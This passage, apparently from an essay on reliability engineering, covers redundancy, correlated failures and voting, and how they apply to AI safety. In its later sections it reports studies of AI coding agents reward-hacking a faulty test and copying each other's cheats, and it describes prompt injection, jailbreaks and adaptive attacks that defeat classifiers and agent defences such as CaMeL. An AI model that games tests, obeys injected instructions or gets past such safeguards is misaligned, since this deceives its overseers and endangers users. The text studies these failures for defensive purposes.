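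Abstention can also give people better work to do. Of the 50 most doubtful labels that the 99% software sets aside, eight are wrong, so about one in six of the labels the pharmacist checks is wrong, instead of one in 100. The two mistakes among the other 950 labels will still reach patients unless somebody checks those too.

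## Building a reliable whole from unreliable parts

The pharmacy could run a second program over the 950 labels that nobody checks, to look for the last two mistakes. If the second program catches nine in ten of the mistakes that the first one misses, only about one label in 5,000 will be wrong. But if both programs were trained on the same faulty dictionary, the second may catch none of them. Unreliable parts can make an extremely reliable whole if they fail on different occasions, but if they fail on the same ones, the whole is no better than one part alone.

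### Repeating a random test

Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, far too large to check by searching for divisors. It commonly uses the Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980. Each round of the test picks a random number, called the base, and does a calculation with it. Some results prove that the number being tested is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers. With any other result, the number passes the round.

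To test 91, for example, the software raises the base to the 45th power, divides by 91 and looks at the remainder. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. With a base of 2 it is 57, so 91 is composite (7 × 13). With a base of 10 the remainder is 90, so 91 passes. Of the 88 bases from 2 to 89, 16 let it pass.

A prime passes every round, while a composite number passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4. If the software picks a new random base each time, a composite number passes *k* rounds with a probability of at most (1/4)^*k*, or about one in a million for 10 rounds and one in a trillion for 20. This limit holds for every composite number because the randomness comes from the test. Users of the simplex method have a weaker assurance because they rely on noise in their data. If the software always used the same bases, the limit would no longer hold, because for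 any fixed list of bases, some composite numbers pass with all of them.

The number of rounds needed depends on how common primes are among the candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is prime and composite numbers pass each round as often as the limit allows. One round would then let through about 250 composites for every prime, and 20 rounds would let through about one for every billion primes.

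### Correcting a program with its own answers

Repetition is less obviously useful when a program makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a method that overcomes this problem for some mathematical functions. Warmbrand (2003) explains the method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, using the example of a program that calculates remainders.

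Suppose a program is meant to give the remainder when a number from 0 to 6,999 is divided by 7, but it gets 5% of these numbers wrong. A user wants the remainder for 1,000, which may be one of the numbers the program gets wrong. The user picks a random number, say 4,390, and works out what to add to it to get 1,000. The numbers wrap round after 6,999, like the hours on a clock, so the answer is 3,610. The user then runs the program on these two numbers instead of on 1,000. It gives remainders of 1 for 4,390 and 5 for 3,610, which add up to 6, the correct remainder for 1,000.

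This works because remainders are linear, meaning that the remainder of a sum is the sum of the remainders (less 7 if the total reaches 7). Each of the two numbers, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number in the range, so the program has a 5% chance of being wrong about each. A trial therefore gives a wrong result at most 10% of the time. If the user runs five trials, with new random numbers each time, and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time. With 15 trials, the chance of a wrong answer is about one in 30,000.

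The original program was right for 95% of numbers and wrong for the rest, whereas the corrected version is right more than 99% of the time for every number. If the original program's error rate were 25%, half the trials could fail, so a majority vote could not be relied on. Multiplication needs more trials because the user has to split both numbers and call the program four times per trial. With a 5% error rate, up to 20% of trials could then fail, and it takes 13 trials to bring the chance of a wrong answer below 1%.

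The user also needs to know that the error rate is low, and can check this without knowing any correct answers. One test takes many random pairs of numbers and checks that the program's answers for the two numbers add up to its answer for their sum. A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so another test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder.

### Asking an AI model again

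Both methods draw fresh random numbers that affect whether an attempt fails, and both use the problem's structure to turn the results into an answer. Running a chatbot several times on one question may do neither. The chatbot chooses its words partly at random, but this won't help if it has learned something false about a drug. And no one knows how to split a medical question into two random questions whose answers add up to the answer to the original.

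Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, and a user takes the majority answer from five attempts. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, the majority will be right 99.1% of the time. If it always answers 900 of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, the majority will be right 90% of the time, just like a single attempt. Voting can even increase the error rate: on a question where the model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of attempts and the right one in the rest, the majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time.

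Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how far the failures of model-written programs are from independent. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems, then simulated votes among three or five programs. Voting among programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was 27% with three programs and 24% with five. Asking the model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The programs' failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, which programmers are also most likely to overlook.

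Most of these models were small or are now old, and the researchers left out very easy and very hard problems, so the percentages may not apply to the best current systems. The results also don't count against rerunning a model when its answers can be reliably checked. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof from many attempts, whereas voting works only if most attempts are right.

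### Safeguards in layers

Designers can combine several different safeguards instead of repeating one, an approach called defence in depth. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from multiple safeguards depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and any one of them can prevent an accident. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together once in ten cases, and nine of them add no protection. A single safeguard that failed once in 100 cases would fail a tenth as often as ten that always fail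 together, but far more often than ten that fail independently.

Most real safeguards lie between these extremes, but even a small overlap in their failures can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails in one case in ten overall. One case in 100 is so unusual that it defeats all of them, and in the other 99 they fail independently. All ten will then fail together about once in 100 cases, 100 million times as often as if all their failures were independent. Adding another ten safeguards of the same kind would make almost no difference.

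### What a common cause does to the sensors

The pressure sensors that vote on whether to shut down a plant have the same problem. Two sensors may come from the same faulty batch, or one technician may set both wrongly. Engineers often allow for this with the beta factor, *β*, the share of a sensor's failures whose cause affects all the sensors at once.

In the earlier example, each sensor had *L* = 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year and operators tested it once a year (*T* = 1). A common cause disables the sensors together, so against this kind of failure they protect the plant no better than one sensor. It adds *βLT*/2 to the probability of failure on demand. The remaining failures are independent, so the earlier formulas still apply to them, with *L* reduced to (1 − *β*)*L*. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, the total is

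((1 − *β*)*LT*)²/3 + *βLT*/2

| Share of failures with a common cause | One sensor | One out of two | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.00013 | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.00033 | 0.00058 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 |

With a beta factor of 10%, a second sensor cuts the chance of missing a danger by a factor of about nine, instead of 75. Common causes account for 90% of the remaining risk. They outweigh independent failures in the two-sensor system once *β* exceeds about 1.3%, and this threshold is lower for more reliable sensors. The choice between the two voting arrangements also matters much less, because two-out-of-three voting misses only about a fifth more dangers than one-out-of-two, instead of three times as many.

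Adding a third sensor that could also trip the plant alone would only lower the probability from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because it could fail from the same causes as the other two. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer, or having a different technician service it, would probably lower it more. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three of its engines on a flight from Miami in the 1980s. The airliner had three engines so that it could survive the loss of one, but mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to all three without the rubber rings that seal them.

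### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. With two programs, a disagreement can trigger a safe state. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if their results differed. This protects trains unless both programs make the same mistake.

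In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In the 1980s, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more.

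Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. Drawing the programs from two universities didn't help, because the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both.

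About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, when checking whether three points lay in a straight line, some students tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. But programs that share a fault can still fail mostly on different tests. The cosine fault made two or more programs fail together on only eight tests.

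Knight and Leveson concluded that voting could still be useful, but would improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicted. They had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that can contain three points.

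When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made and left those that several shared. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged less than one failure per group. A two-thirds cut in failures is worth having when another program costs little to produce, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the failures several hundredfold.

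### Do AI safety techniques share weaknesses?

AI developers who rely on several imperfect safety techniques need to know whether those techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In three of them, a model learns from feedback given by people, another AI system, or a supervisor less capable than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification trains AI systems on tasks that a person has broken into easier parts. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

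Dung and Mai then judged whether each technique could fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| A model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| A model starts pretending to be safe early in training | The three feedback techniques and representation engineering |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | The three feedback techniques and debate |
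| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | The three feedback techniques and debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | The three feedback techniques and debate |
| AI systems collude with each other | Feedback from AI, feedback from a weaker supervisor, and debate |
| Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI and iterated amplification |

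The three feedback techniques require few resources and fit easily into current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only condition that threatens both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice or can be combined with current training.

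They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with different weaknesses. Suppose an existing safeguard fails in 10% of cases. Adding a second that fails in 5% of cases, all among that 10%, would reduce the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails in 20% of cases, independently of the first, would reduce it to 2%.

The ratings are judgements based on reading and argument, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They rated three combinations as unclear, and they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although their table rates it as prone to neither. The ratings record only whether a technique *could* fail under a condition, not how often it would. As with the students' cosines, two techniques with the same weakness might fail on different occasions. The analysis is a reasonable guide to which combinations researchers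 should test, but they can't calculate a joint failure rate from it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Parts that fail independently when kept apart may stop doing so once they can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent was cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

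The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Suppose a company gives a problem to three such agents and uses whatever at least two of them submit. If each cheats 7% of the time independently, at least two will cheat in 1.4% of cases. If two of the agents first see the third one's accepted work, and copy any cheat in it 94% of the time, at least two will cheat in about 7% of cases, so the vote is no better than a single agent.

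Shared instructions can also be a common cause of failure. Among agents that had not seen anyone else's work, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, compared with only 4 of 68 when the instructions omitted this.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. The record still contained code that passed the test, which no honest program could do. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that had been accepted.

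Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread evidently depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary work.

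A company that wants several agents to check each other can have each one submit its answer before it sees the others'. This keeps one agent's cheat from spreading to the others through the record, though agents built on the same model may still make the same mistakes. The agents also lose much of the benefit of teamwork, because they can no longer build on each other's ideas.

### Removing the hazard instead

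Dulac and colleagues think engineers turn to redundancy too readily. They rank it, along with added protective systems, among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or by simplifying the design so that a problem in one part can't spread to others. The pipe in the earlier example needed sensors, a controller and a valve because it could withstand only 48 bar. A pipe that could withstand the pump's maximum pressure wouldn't need them.

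Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backup parts can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber rings to seal each joint in its booster rockets, and NASA launched it in cold weather partly because managers trusted the second ring to hold if the first failed. The failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Redundancy doesn't help when every part works as specified but the specification is wrong. Three copies of the Mars Polar Lander's software would all have switched off the engines too early.

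Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations take a more favourable view of redundancy. They point to aircraft carriers, where at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Dulac and colleagues reply that redundancy works there because the operation is fairly simple and well understood, and because crews can usually delay or divert a landing when something goes wrong.

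A stronger argument for redundancy is that some hazards can't be removed without defeating the system's purpose. An airliner has to carry fuel, and an AI agent that can repair a database can also damage it. Designers also can't remove a hazard they haven't thought of, but a general safeguard may still limit the harm. Dulac and colleagues themselves cite lifeboats, which save people whether or not anyone predicted why the ship would sink.

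These arguments support removing hazards where practical and guarding against the rest with safeguards that differ from each other as much as possible. The pharmacy could have a translator prepare a list of approved phrases for common instructions, such as "take one tablet twice a day", and let the software choose only from that list. The software could no longer generate a wrong translation, though it might still pick the wrong phrase. But a mistake in an approved phrase would appear on every label that used it, so a second translator should check the list without seeing the first one's notes.

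## Attackers and unfamiliar conditions

A success rate describes only the kind of cases it was measured on. The pharmacy's figure of 99% is for the labels its doctors usually write. It would mean little if someone deliberately sent in labels that the software gets wrong, or if the pharmacy started supplying vets. A technique that nearly always works can fail nearly every time when an attacker chooses the cases or when conditions change.

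### When someone chooses the failures

Suppose a bank's filter stops 99% of fraudulent payments. If 10,000 fraudsters each try one payment without knowing what the filter looks for, about 100 payments get through. But a fraudster who succeeds can make the same kind of payment again and tell the others how. If all 10,000 copy it the next month and the filter hasn't changed, nearly every payment gets through.

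Finding the first payment that gets past the filter is not especially hard. By the earlier formula for repeated use, someone who tries different payments at random has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A real fraudster will probably do better by learning from the payments the filter rejects.

If each attempt costs $5 and has a 1% chance of success, fraudsters will spend an average of $500 to find the first payment that works. The attack is profitable if they can make more than $500 from it before the bank notices. A filter that stopped 99.9% of attempts would raise the average cost to $5,000. The bank could also make each attempt more expensive by closing the accounts of people it catches, or reduce the proceeds by spotting repeated payments sooner. The filter's success rate is therefore better evidence of how much attackers must spend to beat it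 than of how often they will beat it.

Some techniques, such as the Miller–Rabin test with unpredictable random numbers, keep their success rate even against an opponent. But an opponent who can set every number in a problem exactly can deliberately make the simplex method slow.

### Why 95% can be a failing grade

An AI agent that handles a person's email has to read whatever strangers send. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or document so that the agent will follow them instead of its user's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. A language model receives its user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow the request and treat the email only as information. In jailbreaking,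 by contrast, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's rules.

Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of prompt injections. Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade", and had already said the same of 99% in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Attackers look for the 1% that gets through. If websites had protected their databases with methods that failed 1% of the time, attackers would have broken in almost at once.

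This argument is strongest where attempts take little effort and one success is enough. Sending an email is easy, and a thief needs to steal a password only once. The argument is weaker where attackers risk getting caught on each attempt or need a long series of successes.

### Twelve defences tested again

Published success rates for AI defences have often held only for the attacks their developers tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

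Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. A model specially trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of the standard attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of the adapted attacks. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. The automated attacks had a success rate of only 69% on a selection of these scenarios.

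The original tests were misleading because they reused known attacks, and developers had often built their defences around similar examples. In most uses of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still some help because those cases keep turning up, but an attacker can avoid them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that nine in ten real attacks would succeed. The researchers still think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

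Even a good test can be narrow, as a case from August 2026 shows. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that decides which actions may go ahead without the user's approval. On his blog, Willison describes a study in which Anthropic slipped a clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. An outside company also made 720 prompt injection attempts against models running in auto mode, and none succeeded.

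Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger announced an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Readers pointed out that it was not strictly a prompt injection, since the agent never obeyed hidden instructions, but it could still take over a user's computer. The 720 failures are evidence about only one family of attacks, and Rehberger used another. Auto mode may still be much safer than asking people to approve every action, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

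### Making attacks expensive

A defence that attackers can beat may still be worth having if beating it takes long enough. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and cut off answers that would, for example, help someone make a chemical weapon. They learn from examples that another model generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

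Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that a chatbot with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the share of successful attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. The chatbot also used 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of requests from ordinary users.

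A 4.4% success rate for attackers is a failing grade by Willison's standard, but a novice who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, getting one answer takes about 23 attempts on average and getting ten takes about 230, which gives the company many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak, Sharma and colleagues' term for a single strategy that works on the great majority of questions in a field, is more dangerous because it turns one success into many, as the fraudsters' payment did.

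Anthropic offered people rewards of up to $15,000 to find universal jailbreaks in an early prototype, and nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. However, the prototype was easy to defend because it also refused many harmless requests. In a later contest, somebody found a universal jailbreak.

The next version works in two stages. A detector that needs very little computing monitors the chatbot's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. The detector can be oversensitive because its false alarms use a little more computing instead of annoying a user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this system with three earlier designs. It counts an attack as serious if the attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered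 in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attackers' queries | Serious attacks found | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 |
| Internal detector, then a large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

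The final system costs far less to run than the earlier ones, adding only about 1% to the cost of running one of Anthropic's large models. It refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 in a million. The evidence that it is also the hardest to beat is weaker, because one serious attack in 198,000 queries is hardly different from two in 226,000. The counts also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but outside experts did, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

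Getting past a defence can also make the model's answers worse. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests of two jailbreaks, a model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The drops differed so much that attackers may well find jailbreaks that do less damage, but for now some of those who get through receive much worse scientific help.

Models have also become harder to fool, even without a separate filter. In 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with written instructions never to reveal passwords or obey commands in emails. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret. Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

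Willison takes this as a sign that developers' training is working, but he still would not rely on that training where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. The game offered contestants only one secret to win, so someone who knew a method that worked on this model could make better use of it elsewhere and had a reason to keep it quiet.

### Limiting what hidden instructions can do

Another approach is to accept that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a model, and to design the system so that little harm results when they do. Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison explains it using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting.

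A planning model receives the request but never the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, get Bob's address from it and send the reminder. A second model reads the email and picks out the address, but cannot send anything or use any other tool. Ordinary software then runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks these labels against rules. One rule might let the agent send messages only to addresses the user already trusts, and ask the user about any others.

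Hidden instructions in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before the system opened the email. They could still make the second model return a false address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the rules. Like the warehouse robot's monitor, CaMeL does not have to detect an attack.

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and office messages. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while the competing system completed 59. Rivals have little incentive to get the best out of CaMeL, but the gap between 77% and 30% also suggests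 that how many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on the model, the rules and the way engineers connect the parts.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. On a different set of tasks, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model has to write a program for handling data it hasn't seen, and stronger models make fewer programming mistakes. The design doesn't suit some jobs at all. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the planning model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are also difficult, because the planning model must prepare for every screen that might appear. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use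 Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Whether the guarantee is worth the drop in completed tasks depends on what an attack would cost. Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month, and each failed task costs $10 of staff time. A drop in the completion rate from 84% to 77% then costs $700 a month. If a successful attack would cost $100,000 and CaMeL would prevent it, CaMeL saves the company money on average when the monthly chance of such an attack is above 0.7%. With a drop of 21.6 points, the threshold is about 2.2%.

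CaMeL's protection has limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes in a malicious one, and that it doesn't stop the agent from showing the user a misleading summary. Private information can leak through side channels, such as how long a program takes to run. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, adds that several data transfers that the rules permit individually may together do something the rules were meant to prevent. False data can also lead the agent to take the wrong one of two options that its program allows. CaMeL checks each action separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole job, such as one requiring the agent to close every security alert it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the complete program against such rules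 before it runs.

Someone also has to write the rules. In Singh and Srinivasa's own experiments, which used a simpler system than CaMeL, cutting an agent off from the network prevented all the harm they observed, but the agent then succeeded in only 12 of 24 ordinary runs. Letting it send messages to an approved service restored its ordinary work but also let secrets out, because the rule restricted where messages could go but not what they could contain. Stricter rules mean more requests for the user's approval, and Willison worries that users who get too many will approve everything.

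The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. When one agent passes an email's contents to another as part of a request, the second treats the whole message as coming from its user. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. All the remaining successful attacks passed from one agent to another in this way. An extension that keeps requests and data apart between agents reduced the success rate to zero.

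In that study, GPT-5.5 also had zero successful attacks against it without CaMeL's protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune. The study used a fixed set of attacks, and a new one might succeed. The extension's result is supported by an argument that also covers attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the software enforces the separation correctly. However, that argument has a limited scope. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, and so did *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) in some of its tests, where one category of attack succeeded against one model in 138 of 141 trials. With the rules switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

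### A car in the rain

Conditions can also change without anyone meaning harm. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might be 10% reliable, or 0%, at high speed in cold rain. Byrnes calls such a car reliable but not robust.

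A small share of unfamiliar cases can account for most failures. If the car fails on 1 in 10,000 dry trips and 9 in 10 trips in cold rain, and 1 trip in 100 is in cold rain, it will fail on about 0.9% of all trips. That is roughly 90 times the failure rate on the track, and almost all the failures happen in the rain. Another million laps indoors would measure the dry failure rate very precisely but would not reveal the failures in rain.

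Unfamiliar conditions, such as rain for a self-driving car, are in some ways easier to deal with than fraudsters, who look for a system's weaknesses and tell each other about them. The car's owner can find out how often it rains, test the car in the wet, or keep it indoors. A car that recognised rain could hand over to its driver, but a system's ability to recognise its own limits may also fail in unfamiliar conditions. The component that judged a language model's trivia answers did more harm than good on a new set of questions, and Waymo's requests for remote help broke down in a large power cut.

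Sometimes engineers cannot test a system beforehand in the real conditions. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built instruments for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They relied on detailed models of how each component behaved, and checked those models against tests of vibration, vacuum, radiation and extreme temperature. The instruments had to pass the tests, and the measurements had to match the models' predictions, because a mismatch would show that the engineers had misunderstood something that might matter near the sun. The instruments worked the first time.

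Byrnes, whose wider argument is about far more capable AI, thinks that language models, like the car, are more reliable than robust, and that nobody understands them well enough to make similar predictions about them. One reader replied that making a model 99.99% reliable at a narrow task would still be a large part of the solution, just as good engineering makes vehicles safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes agreed that it was better than nothing. The reader has a good case for a narrow task if the operator can keep the model to the conditions it was tested in. The pharmacy can do this by sending every veterinary prescription to a human translator. A company can't do it if its agent reads email from strangers, because the strangers decide what the agent reads.

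## What testing can show about rare failures

Rare failures are hard to measure even when the conditions of use match the conditions of testing. Suppose the pharmacy checks 300 labels picked at random from its ordinary work and finds no mistakes. Even if the software got one label in 500 wrong, it would have a 55% chance of passing this test.

### The rule of three

A test without failures can't prove that a technique never fails, but it can rule out high failure rates. The chance of *n* independent uses without a failure is, as before, (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which

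(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The pharmacy's 300 clean labels put the software's error rate below 1%, and 3,000 would put it below 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that software with an error rate above the limit would pass such a test less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If the test finds one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

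The rule applies to hours as well as uses, provided the failure rate stays constant. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is less than one in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 34 years on 10,000 units, running day and night.

### Two arguments from the 1990s

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that these numbers make it infeasible to establish the reliability of the most critical software by testing. Their example used a target ten times stricter, one failure in ten billion hours. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. A test that stops at the first failure is also poor at telling good systems from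 bad ones. If it rejects only 5% of the systems that meet the target, it will accept more than half of those that fail at ten times the target rate. Waiting for three failures reduces both errors to a tolerable level but takes 342 years.

Predicting a very low failure rate from the trend as programmers fix faults could still require decades of testing. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to one failure in a billion hours, assuming that the program handled only one input a minute. Programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach that rate, and finding the last one alone would take 42 years, even if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than the program would in use.

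Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing improves reliability more and more slowly because it finds the faults that cause frequent failures first and leaves the rare ones. In a command-and-control system they analysed, almost 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that removing 100 faults this rare prevents only 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

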